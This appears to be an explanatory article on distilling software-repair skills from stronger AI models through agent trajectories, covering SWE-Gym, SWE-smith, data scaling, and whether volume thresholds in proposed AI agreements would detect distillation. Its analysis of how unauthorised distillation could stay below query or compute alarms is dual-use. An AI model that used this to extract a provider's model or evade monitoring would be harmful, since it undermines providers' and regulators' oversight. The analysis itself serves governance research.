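# Distilling a single skill: how much output from a stronger AI model it takes, and whether volume limits would notice

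## What does it mean to distill one skill from a stronger model?

Distillation means training one AI model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The teacher is usually stronger, and the developer wants a student that does nearly as well but costs less to run. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. Anyone else who can send a model requests and keep the answers can distill it too, with or without the owner's permission.

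A developer can aim for a *narrow target*, such as one domain, one type of task, or a single codebase, rather than try to copy everything the teacher can do. *OriGent* (2026) describes a student for hardware engineering that learned from 8,447 recorded runs of a DeepSeek model. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a student fitted to a single software repository, an even narrower target. Intuitively, a narrow target should take less teacher output than a broad one. How much less it takes matters to anyone who hopes to detect distillation by the volume of output used.

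### Matching probabilities and copying text

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), but the idea is older. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, credits it to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used a large model to generate data and then trained a small one on it. Hinton and his colleagues wanted to get more out of each example. An image classifier gives every class a probability, including the wrong ones. It may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. These small probabilities carry information about how the large model relates the classes to one another, which the label "BMW" alone leaves out.

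So the student learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Because the wrong answers often have probabilities too close to zero to influence training, the method first flattens them with a "temperature" T. If the network's raw score for class i is zᵢ, the probability becomes

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In an invented example, the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can learn from the ordering of the wrong answers.

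On a standard test of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally without regularization, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the big one's softened probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every picture of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single bias setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities the big network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

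This is a case of learning a lot from little data, but it depends on access to the probabilities. Most people reach the strongest models through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send requests to a company's model and usually returns only text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from text alone, treats this as the practical reality with proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post from February 2026, says that the 2015 technique does not work through an API and that people now use "distillation" for any training on a stronger model's outputs.

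What the student loses is easy to see in an example. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among many candidates. Suppose that at some point in a program the teacher gives 60% to `return` and 30% to `raise`. A student with access to the probabilities learns that both are live options, and in what ratio. A student with only the text sees `return`, and would need many samples from the same point to recover the ratio. In mathematical terms, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the teacher's distribution collapses to a single token with probability one, and the training objective becomes

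L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t and p is the probability the student gave it. Training lowers L by making the teacher's words more likely. Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) had already done this for machine translation, training a student on the teacher's complete translations.

An *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, does expose its probabilities. Even so, most experiments on agents use text, so "distillation" below means training on text unless stated otherwise. An API provider may also hide some of the text. Interconnects notes that Google's Gemini quickly went from showing users its reasoning to hiding it, so a student model trained on its output would get the answers but less of the reasoning behind them.

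### Learning from the record of an agent

The objective above is that of *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further to reproduce example outputs. Fine-tuning adjusts a student that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text and code.

With a chatbot, an example is a question and an answer. An example from an agent is more complicated, because the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. The *scaffold* (some authors say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools and feeds the results back. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run on one task, including the model's reasoning, its actions and everything the tools returned. In the short invented trajectory below, an agent fixes a bug in a shop's reporting software.

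| Text in the record | Where it came from | Does the student learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly report crashes for shops with no orders. | The task | No |
| The report probably divides by the number of orders. Search the code for `average_order`. | Teacher | Yes |
| `report.py`, line 12: `return total / len(orders)` | Tool | No |
| An empty list makes this a division by zero. Change line 12 to `return total / len(orders) if orders else 0`. | Teacher | Yes |
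| File saved. | Tool | No |
| Run the test suite. | Teacher | Yes |
| 14 tests passed. | Tool | No |
| The crash no longer occurs. Submit the patch. | Teacher | Yes |

The last column follows standard practice. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, write a trajectory as a question followed by repeated triples of reasoning, action and observation, ending in an answer. They note that the usual training objective counts only the tokens the model wrote. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses the same rule and keeps tool outputs in the context. The student therefore has line 12 as input while it learns to write the fix, but it isn't trained to predict line 12. That makes sense, since real tools will supply such lines when the student is used.

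The student therefore copies the teacher's mistakes along with its good moves. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues that a trajectory is worth no more than its weakest step, and that a correct final patch (the set of line-by-line changes to the code) does not make up for a run full of pointless searching. Shen and colleagues are less strict. They value a trajectory for the skills it shows, such as finding one's way around a codebase, and do not require the patch to be fully correct. *OriGent* falls between the two. Its developers excluded turns with malformed tool calls or very long reasoning from the training objective, but kept turns that caused compiler failures to show the student how the teacher recovers.

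Recovery matters because the student will make mistakes the teacher never made. It trains on the teacher's path through a task, but when it does the task itself, it has to continue from its own earlier steps. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this mismatch compounds over a long run. Some methods address this by having the teacher score the student's own attempts, which requires continued access to the teacher. Training on saved trajectories does not.

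Developers often use *rejection sampling*, in which the teacher attempts many tasks and only the attempts that pass a check go into the training set. The published size of a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much the teacher generated. If the teacher succeeds one time in four and the developer keeps every success, a dataset of 1,000 trajectories requires 4,000 runs. *Generation compute* means the computing operations the teacher uses for all the runs, including the failures.

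### Exchanges are not trajectories

An *exchange* is one request to a model and its reply. In the invented run above, the teacher replied four times, so the trajectory contained four exchanges. Real runs are much longer. *OriGent* kept trajectories with up to 300 model turns. If each turn was one request, its 8,447 trajectories contain at most about 2.5 million exchanges, and probably far fewer, because few runs would reach 300 turns.

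People who build training sets usually count trajectories, while companies that monitor their own traffic tend to count exchanges. Anthropic, for example, reported distillation campaigns totalling over 16 million exchanges but did not say how many went into a typical task. Comparing the two kinds of figure without converting them can be misleading by a factor of a hundred or more.

Tokens are a third unit, but the total depends on whether repeated input is counted. The model has no memory between requests, so the scaffold sends the whole history again each time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how that research group runs a coding benchmark, token usage therefore grows quadratically with the number of calls. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 600 tokens to the record. The finished trajectory is 30,000 tokens long, a plausible length for a coding task,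 but the teacher has processed 600 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 765,000 tokens to produce it. Caching makes much of that rereading cheap, so the cost rises less steeply than the token count. Still, a provider that meters all tokens would count about 25 times as many as end up in the training file.

### The benchmark behind most of the numbers

Much of the evidence on trajectories comes from software engineering, and most of it uses one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench took real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch. The patch counts as a fix if it makes the hidden tests that failed before pass, without breaking any that already passed. A model's *resolve rate* is the share of issues it fixes by this standard.

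Many of the original issues were vague or had unfair tests. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each issue, and OpenAI released 500 that passed. Each issue is therefore worth 0.2 percentage points. At a resolve rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2 points, so small differences between two student models mean little. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, can matter more than the model itself. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on an easier version of the test ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

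In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. Material flaws affected 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole test. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so their training data had included those tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

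A resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a bad measure of how good a coding agent is, but it remains useful for comparing training sets. If the same student in the same scaffold does better after training on one set than on another, the benchmark's flaws affect both results, so most of the difference should come from the data. Contamination still complicates this slightly, because a student that saw the answers in its earlier training may need only a little further training to use them.

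### The claim about volume

Some proposals for governing AI would restrict large training runs but leave ordinary use alone. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement that would cap the computing operations used in new training but let people keep using existing models (*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*). Inspectors would need a way to tell training from use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that coarse measurements, such as a data center's power draw, might be enough, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that states could blur the distinction.

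Distillation blurs it without anyone trying. While the teacher produces trajectories, it is simply a model answering requests, as it would be for a paying customer. Training begins only when someone fine-tunes the student, perhaps in another building or another country. One possible response is a *volume threshold*: a rule or alarm triggered by an amount of computing, tokens or queries, whatever their content. The objection to relying on one runs like this:

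1. A narrow skill, including a dangerous or strategically valuable one, takes little data to distill.
2. Little data means little computing and few queries.
3. Therefore volume thresholds will miss it.

A small dataset might be enough only for a student that nearly has the skill already, in which case the training is *elicitation*, which brings out an ability that earlier training put there. A few thousand examples could then be enough for one student and useless for another. Even a few trajectories can take a lot of computation to produce if the teacher fails often or the runs are long. Whether a threshold misses something depends on what it counts and where it is set, since a limit on the operations in one training run and an alarm on one customer's monthly queries would catch quite different things.

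## How are software-engineering trajectories made and learned from?

A developer who wants to record a teacher fixing software needs a bug, a copy of the software that runs, and tests that show whether the fix worked. In 2024 bugs were plentiful, but runnable copies and tests were scarce. SWE-bench came with 19,008 extra issues for training, but these included only the final human patches. Without a runnable copy of the code, a teacher couldn't try anything out and nobody could check its answer. SWE-Gym addressed this by starting with real bugs and rebuilding the software around them, while SWE-smith started with working software and added bugs to it.

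### SWE-Gym: rebuilding the software around real bugs

SWE-Gym dates from December 2024, so its models are old, but later projects still use its tasks and basic recipe. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started by extracting 64,689 past issues from 358 widely used Python projects on GitHub. Each issue comes with the code as it stood at the time, the developers' fix and some tests.

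Getting old code to run is hard, because each version of a project depends on particular versions of other packages, and Python has no universal way to install them. So Pan and colleagues narrowed the collection to 11 projects, none of them in SWE-bench, and spent about 200 hours working out the installation, largely by hand. They kept an issue only if the developers' fix made more tests pass, which left 2,438 tasks.

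Two teacher models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then attempted the tasks in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that gives a model a command line and a file editor. Runs were kept only if they passed the projects' own tests. GPT-4o succeeded in 299 of 4,876 attempts (about 6%) on the full collection. Claude tried only a subset of 230 easier tasks, once each, and solved 67 (29%). GPT-4o solved 19 of those tasks under the same settings.

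The teachers produced 491 successes and 5,557 failures, so each kept trajectory took about 12 runs. Successes averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. Failures were nearly as long, so there was roughly ten times as much discarded text as kept text. The 491 trajectories cover only 294 different tasks because the teachers solved some tasks several times.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, on these trajectories. The largest, with 32 billion parameters (32B), resolved 7.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before training and 20.6% afterwards.

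### SWE-smith: putting bugs into working software

Producing more of this data used to take proportionally more manual work. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of that work by getting the software to run before planting bugs in it. In its pipeline, released in April 2025, an agent installs the latest version of a project and runs its tests. A person then spends about eight minutes reviewing what the agent did, and accepts the project if more than 80% of its tests pass. All the bugs planted in that version can then share one environment. The environments for all 128 projects take up 295 gigabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for SWE-Gym's 11 projects.

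Yang and colleagues planted bugs in four ways:

- **Written by a language model.** In the "LM Modify" variant, the model gets a working function and instructions to break it subtly. In "LM Rewrite" it gets only the function's header and description, and has to write the body again. Nobody asks it for a bug, but it often makes one.
- **Procedural.** A script changes the code by fixed rules, such as deleting a loop, swapping the two branches of a condition or turning a plus into a minus.
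- **Combined.** A script merges several bugs from the same file or folder, so that the fix needs edits in more than one place.
- **"PR Mirror".** A language model gets a past pull request (a change that someone proposed to the project) and rewrites the current files to undo it. This brings back a problem that real developers once dealt with.

A planted bug may have no visible effect, or the tests may not cover that part of the code. So the pipeline runs the test suite on every candidate and keeps only those that make at least one passing test fail. About half of the 100,074 candidates met this condition.

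| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks kept | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| LM Rewrite | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
| Procedural | 40.2% | 15,641 | none |
| Combined | 96.9% | 10,092 | none |
| PR Mirror | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |

Combined bugs nearly always work because the script merges only bugs that have already broken a test.

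The agent also needs an issue to read, which another language model writes from the bug's patch, the code of one broken test and the error output. That model is also given a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as a style example. The student therefore trains on problem descriptions that imitate those in the benchmark it will later be tested on, which may raise its score slightly for reasons unrelated to skill at fixing bugs.

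Making all 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one author's time. That price includes issue text for only 10,000 of the tasks, and adding the rest at 2.54 cents each would cost about $1,000 more. Even then, the method is much cheaper than the older one. For Flask, a popular web framework, building SWE-bench's 11 tasks took an estimated 38 hours of human work. Yang and colleagues made 267 Flask tasks with ten minutes of human work and $2.47.

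The savings reduce the quality of the tasks. Unlike in SWE-bench, the broken tests stay in the project, where the agent can find and run them. Yang and colleagues consider this fine for training, but say the tasks are unsuitable for evaluation as they stand.

### From 17,906 attempts to 5,016 trajectories

For the main training set, the teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in another open-source scaffold, SWE-agent. Each run was limited to 75 steps and $2. Yang and colleagues had already collected 5,105 successes while comparing kinds of bugs. Those comparisons favoured PR Mirror and LM Rewrite, so they also had the teacher attempt every task of those two kinds. In total, it made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the 50,000 tasks and succeeded 6,457 times, or 36%.

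They then kept at most three trajectories per task, which left 5,016 trajectories averaging 29 actions each. Each kept trajectory therefore took about 3.6 runs, compared with 12 for SWE-Gym.

A better teacher explains part of that difference, but the tasks were probably easier too. In a side experiment, GPT-4o solved 89 of 200 random SWE-smith tasks (45%), compared with 6% of SWE-Gym's full collection. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the scaffolds differed and the SWE-smith tests were visible, but the gap is very large. The number of runs needed to build a dataset depends on the tasks as much as on the teacher, so someone who can choose easy tasks can get the same number of trajectories from far fewer requests.

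Claude calls its tools through a structured interface, while the student writes its thought and its command as tagged text. Yang and colleagues had to convert every trajectory to the student's format because training on the originals did not work.

The student was again the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%, the best result for an open-weight model at the time. Its teacher scored 58.2% in the same scaffold.

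Having ten times the data can't explain all of the improvement over SWE-Gym. When Yang and colleagues trained the same student on only 500 trajectories, close to SWE-Gym's 491, it scored 28.2%, well above SWE-Gym's 20.6%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task quality, because the scaffold and the mix of teacher models also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced most of the successes behind the 500, while GPT-4o produced 424 of SWE-Gym's 491. The 28.2% is therefore better evidence of how much this student could improve with 500 trajectories than of whether synthetic bugs make better training tasks.

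### Which trajectories teach the most

To compare kinds of bug, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller, 7B student separately on 507 trajectories of each kind. The student's resolve rate was 9.2% with PR Mirror, 8.8% with LM Rewrite, 8.6% with procedural bugs and 5.7% with LM Modify. The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the top three are tied, and even the poor result for LM Modify would be weak evidence on its own.

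Later experiments back this up, though, and suggest that bugs a model makes on purpose tend to be poor training material. Yang and colleagues had noticed that most LM Modify bugs were simple mix-ups of variables, even though the instructions suggested many other kinds. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a different kind of training. A model told simply to introduce a bug made trivial one-line changes, and these gave the weakest results of the methods they tried. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed three software engineers pairs of synthetic and real bugs and asked which they would be more likely to meet at work. The engineers found the best set of LM Rewrite bugs about as plausible as real ones, and LM Modify bugs much less so.

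The source of extra trajectories has a modest effect once a student has plenty of data. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32B student on 5,600 trajectories, reaching a score of 49.9%, and then added 1,200 more from one source at a time. Trajectories from more SWE-smith tasks raised the score to 50.5%, and those from bugs that an agent had made by accident while adding a new feature raised it to 51.9%. Trajectories from bugs that the same kind of agent had made deliberately did not raise it.

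Training on harder tasks did not produce better students in an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They trained a model to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard, and built four sets of 500 trajectories of increasing difficulty. Students trained on these sets scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, which shows no trend. The teacher had solved 58.6% of the easy tasks but only 17.0% of the hard ones, so a trajectory from a hard task took more than three times as many attempts, with no measurable benefit to a student at this level. A stronger student that already solves the easy tasks might benefit from harder ones.

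Variety does help. With 700 trajectories in every case, students did better as the number of projects in the data rose from 4 to 100, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. (A student meant for one project is an exception, since it gains more on that project from trajectories made there.)

The wording of the issues made little difference to scores. Students trained on 259 trajectories each scored 7.7% with machine-written issues, 7.8% with the original human ones, 6.4% with fixed templates, and 7.3% when the agent was simply shown a failing test. These differences are within the margin of error. But the student trained on machine-written issues tried to reproduce the bug before fixing it in 379 of 500 benchmark runs, compared with 127 for the one trained on failing tests. The failing test had already reproduced the bug for the second student's teacher, so the student didn't learn to do so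 routinely.

Both projects also limited how often one task could appear. When a teacher attempts each task many times, easy tasks yield many successful runs and hard ones few or none, which skews the training set towards easy tasks. Yang and colleagues say that repeatedly solved tasks made the student worse, but they give no figures. Pan and colleagues tested different limits with a 7B student. Training on all 172 successful runs gave a resolve rate of 9.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-issue version of SWE-bench. Keeping at most two runs per task left 62 runs and gave 9.7%. A limit of three gave 7.7%, lower than either, so most of these differences are probably noise. It is fair to conclude that the 110 extra runs didn't help, but less clear whether they did harm.

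How much the teacher writes between its actions matters more than any of these choices. Sonwane and colleagues tried three teachers on the same collections of bugs. GPT-5 solved more of the bugs than Claude Sonnet 4, but its student reached only 31.4%, while Claude's reached 49.9%. GPT-4o's student reached 21.6%, which was below the 25.0% that the student had scored before training. Claude wrote a comment alongside its tool calls about 30 times per run, GPT-4o about six times, and GPT-5 less than once. The teachers also differ in other ways, so the comments may not explain the whole gap. But Sonwane and colleagues think the comments are essential, because they give the student the reason for each action. If so, a provider that returns tool calls without the reasoning behind them makes its model much harder to learn from, whatever the volume of requests.

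Filtering trajectories by test results is useful but crude. Yang and colleagues found that, on sets of 100 to 1,600 trajectories, training on successful runs beat training on a random mixture of successes and failures. More recent work also selects among the successes. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that training on 1,800 curated trajectories on SWE-Gym tasks improved results by up to 10.8 points over filtering by test results alone. In *SWE-Prime* (2026), students trained on a selected part of the successful runs outperformed students trained on all of them. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) describes a way to score runs without an AI judge, using seven structural measures based on the idea that a good run concentrates more and more on the relevant code.

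### What the student visibly learns

A rising resolve rate could mean that the student has become better at finding and fixing bugs, or only that it has stopped wasting turns. Pan and colleagues measured two kinds of waste on SWE-bench Verified: repeating the same action three times in a row, and finishing without editing any code, which they call an empty patch.

| Student | Resolve rate | Runs with repeated actions | Empty patches |
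|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.8% → 10.6% | 39.6% → 21.0% | 45.8% → 33.8% |
| 14B | 4.0% → 16.4% | 32.1% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 14.5% |
| 32B | 7.0% → 20.6% | 29.4% → 23.8% | 9.5% → 13.8% |

Part of the 14B student's gain clearly came from learning to make a code change before ending its run. It left the code untouched in almost half its runs before training and in about one in seven afterwards. The 32B student already edited code in nine out of ten runs before training, and did so slightly less often afterwards, but its edits worked more often. Of its runs that changed any code, about 8% resolved the issue before training and about 24% did afterwards.

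Much of what the 32B model learned from the trajectories seems to have been how to organise a long task by itself. Pan and colleagues also ran the untrained models in Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed sequence of stages instead of letting it plan. There the untrained 32B model resolved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite. In OpenHands it resolved 3.0% before training and only 15.3% after training on 491 trajectories. So the model could already fix many of these bugs when the scaffold organised the work.

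Repetition remained a problem with ten times the data. In more than a quarter of its runs, SWE-smith's 32B student issued the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, often paging through a file instead of searching it. Its teacher did so in fewer than 4% of runs. Runs with a streak of ten failed 89% of the time. More than half of the student's failed runs hit the step or cost limit, many before the student had changed any source code.

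Yang and colleagues tried to fix the failures by stopping the loops. They changed the scaffold so that it warned the student about repetition and then made it choose another command. The loops became much rarer, but the resolve rate fell slightly, to 38.4%. They suggest that repetition is a symptom of the student not knowing what to do next. SWE-Gym's training therefore probably reduced looping by giving the student better ideas about the next step, and a drop in looping alone would not have been worth much.

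The skill barely transferred to other programming languages. Training on five thousand trajectories from Python projects had closed most of the student's gap to the teacher on Python issues. Yang and colleagues then built a second benchmark of 300 issues in nine other languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of them, while the student resolved 8.4%, up from 6.5% before training. After reading some of the student's runs, they suspect that it had become better at working through many steps but sometimes wrote Python-like code in files that were plainly in another language.

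### Training on the student's own successes

Pan and colleagues tested whether their 32B student could improve by training on its own successes, which might make a teacher unnecessary. The student made six attempts at every SWE-Gym task, which yielded 868 successful trajectories from about 14,600 runs. They added these to the teachers' 491 and trained the original model again on the mixture. Its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

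They didn't establish why, but guessed that the method was too simple or the model too weak. The experiment suggests two more specific reasons. First, nearly two-thirds of the new training set came from runs on tasks the student could already solve, and with six attempts at each, the easiest tasks would be heavily over-represented. Second, a run that loops for a while and then stumbles on the answer still passes the tests, so the student would also have been training on its own bad habits.

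Self-training did no harm in Moatless Tools, where the fixed stages leave less room for such habits, but it helped only a little. Over two rounds, the 7B model rose from 7.0% to 10.0% on SWE-bench Lite. The 32B model rose from 19.0% to 19.7%, a difference of two issues, and then stopped improving.

This was a limit of the method at the time. Wei and colleagues later got a 32B model to improve by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified using only its own attempts. The model plants bugs in real projects and then tries to repair them. The main difference from the earlier method is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful repairs and penalises failed ones, so the model also learns from its failures. It also gets a reward for planting bugs that it can fix only some of the time, which discourages it from planting easy ones. Its failed repairs become new bugs for it to work on.

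A teacher can still add to what a student learns by self-play. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the teacher's solution to the fine-tuning data only when the student fails every attempt at a task and the teacher solves it reliably. It then uses reinforcement learning on tasks that the student sometimes solves. Starting from 101 issues, this raised a 30B student from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 2.6 points more than the student achieved by self-play alone. The lead is small, but it suggests that a developer could let the student practise by itself on whatever it can partly do, and collect outside trajectories only for tasks where practice doesn't help.

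### A second model to choose among attempts

SWE-Gym's best-known figure is probably 32.0%, rather than 20.6%. Both figures come from the same student, but for the higher one, the student attempts each issue 16 times and a second model, the *verifier*, chooses which attempt to submit.

The verifier is another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, fine-tuned to read a whole trajectory and answer whether it solved the problem. To rank attempts, Pan and colleagues need a score instead of a plain yes or no, so they use the probabilities the verifier gives to the two answers:

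r = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the attempt scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the submission. The verifier never runs the hidden tests, as doing so would amount to looking up the answer.

The verifier's training data came from existing runs. Pan and colleagues took 443 successes by the teachers and 875 by the student, and added an equal number of failures from each group. Failed runs are useless for training the student, but they are essential for teaching the verifier to recognize failure. A verifier trained only on the teachers' runs levelled off at about 22%, whereas one trained in the same way on the mixture reached about 27% with eight attempts. This is probably because the verifier has to judge the student's work, and the student makes different mistakes from GPT-4o or Claude.

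At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the issues. A perfect verifier would have reached that figure, so this one captured about half of the possible gain over a single attempt. Later verifiers do better. *SWE-RM* (2025) keeps the yes-or-no format but draws its training runs from several collections of tasks, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a verifier that predicts a test report for the patch and judges the patch from that report. Choosing among eight attempts, this verifier raised a 32B agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reached about 59.5% on the same attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same verifier and simulates the tests three times for each patch for a steadier estimate.

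Scores like these aren't comparable to single-attempt scores. SWE-Gym's score rises from 20.6% to 32.0%, closer to SWE-smith's 40.2%, only because the student had 16 tries at each issue. The extra computing happens on the student's side every time someone uses it, and isn't counted in the number of requests to the teacher.

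## How much does performance rise with more trajectories?

Between December 2024 and mid-2026, public sets of software-repair trajectories grew from SWE-Gym's 491 to more than 200,000, and the students' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to just over 60% with a single attempt per issue. More data explains only part of this rise, because teachers, students and scaffolds also improved.

Most of the new trajectories come from open-weight teachers. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used runs of DeepSeek-V3 and left most of them untested. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a larger effort in which AI agents turned past changes to 5,200 projects into 100,000 runnable tasks. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) goes further still and covers nine programming languages. The exception is *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu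 and colleagues, 2026), which selected a few thousand runs of Claude and GPT models.

| Study | Student | Teacher | Trajectories kept | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Patches to Trajectories* | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 1,800 | OpenHands | about 7% → 50.4% |
| Liang, Lyu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini | 3,693 | R2E-Gym | 4.0% → 30.0% |
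| *SWE-Master* | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | 12,567 | R2E-Gym | 6.2% → 57.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 16,639 | OpenHands | about 7% → 34.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | OpenHands | 22.0% → 64.0% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | OpenHands, SWE-agent | 51.6% → 61.7% |

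All these scores follow supervised fine-tuning alone. R2E-Gym is a lighter adaptation of OpenHands. "A3B" means the model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

### Why these results do not form a curve

Scores do not consistently rise with the number of trajectories. Of two 32B students that started as the same model, the one trained on 1,800 trajectories scored 16 points higher than the one trained on 16,639.

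Three of the studies used SWE-Gym's tasks, so comparing them gives a good idea of how much changed besides the number of trajectories. Pan and colleagues' 491 trajectories, mostly by GPT-4o, brought the 32B student to 20.6%. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used a newer teacher, which produced about 630 successes in one pass over the tasks. The same student, trained on those in the same scaffold, reached 39.6%. Zhao and colleagues then used the tasks with another teacher and a newer student, which reached 54.8%. The change of teacher may not explain all of the rise from 20.6% to 39.6%, because the student in the second study also trained on records of up to 131,072 tokens, four times its original limit. But all three studies used the same tasks, and the number of trajectories differed little between the first two.

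The students' starting points matter too. The Qwen3-Coder student gained only 10 points from the largest dataset, but it could already fix half the issues. Ahmad and colleagues also trained two related models that started at 22.0%. After training, they scored between 51.8% and 56.0%, within 1 to 7 points of the Coder model trained on the same kind of traces. The data nearly closed a 30-point gap, so the small gain in the last row of the table doesn't mean the trajectories were poor.

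Test conditions can shift a score by several points. When Ahmad and colleagues ran the Scale-SWE student in their own version of OpenHands, it scored 59.2% instead of 64.0%. Their own students scored 1 to 4 points lower when tested in a different scaffold from the one used in training.

### Growth within a single study

The clearest curve comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained the same students on progressively larger samples of the same trajectories. Their 7B student scored 1.8% before training, 13.0% after 574 trajectories and 22.8% after 16,639. In between, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. A line through the two published end points is

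score ≈ 13.0 + 2.0 × log₂(n / 574)

where n is the number of trajectories and the score is in percentage points. Each doubling of the data therefore added about two points.

Each doubling of the number of trajectories adds about two points, so each further point takes more trajectories than the last. The first 574 trajectories raised the score by 11.2 points, or one point for every 51 trajectories. The next 16,065 raised it by 9.8 points, or one for every 1,640. If the trend continued, gaining another 9.8 points would take about 480,000 trajectories in total. Wang and colleagues saw no flattening within the range they tested, and their 32B student improved more steeply than the 7B one.

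Other studies also found that more data helps in this range. Pan and colleagues saw consistent gains up to the full 491 trajectories. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports the same pattern with over 8,000 tested trajectories, which brought a 32B student to 38.0%. The same student scored slightly higher with SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories, which is another reason not to compare dataset sizes across studies.

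*SWE-Master* includes a curve that does flatten. The 32B student's score rises logarithmically from 6.2% to 57.8% as the training data grows from zero to 60,000 samples, with little improvement after 48,000. But the 60,000 samples probably include repeats, so the flattening may not show where new trajectories stop helping. The study lists only 52,845 correct trajectories before filtering and 12,567 after it. Training made five passes over the data, which would come to about 63,000 samples.

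If the larger figure does count repeats, performance begins to flatten towards the end of the fourth pass through the same trajectories. That would mean further repetition had stopped helping, as expected, and 48,000 different trajectories might have improved the student more. The count also affects estimates of how much teacher output the result required, since 60,000 is almost five times 12,567.

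Training on more trajectories made the student more efficient as well as better at fixing bugs. Its average run shortened from about 115 turns to 94, and it wrote about 14% less reasoning per issue.

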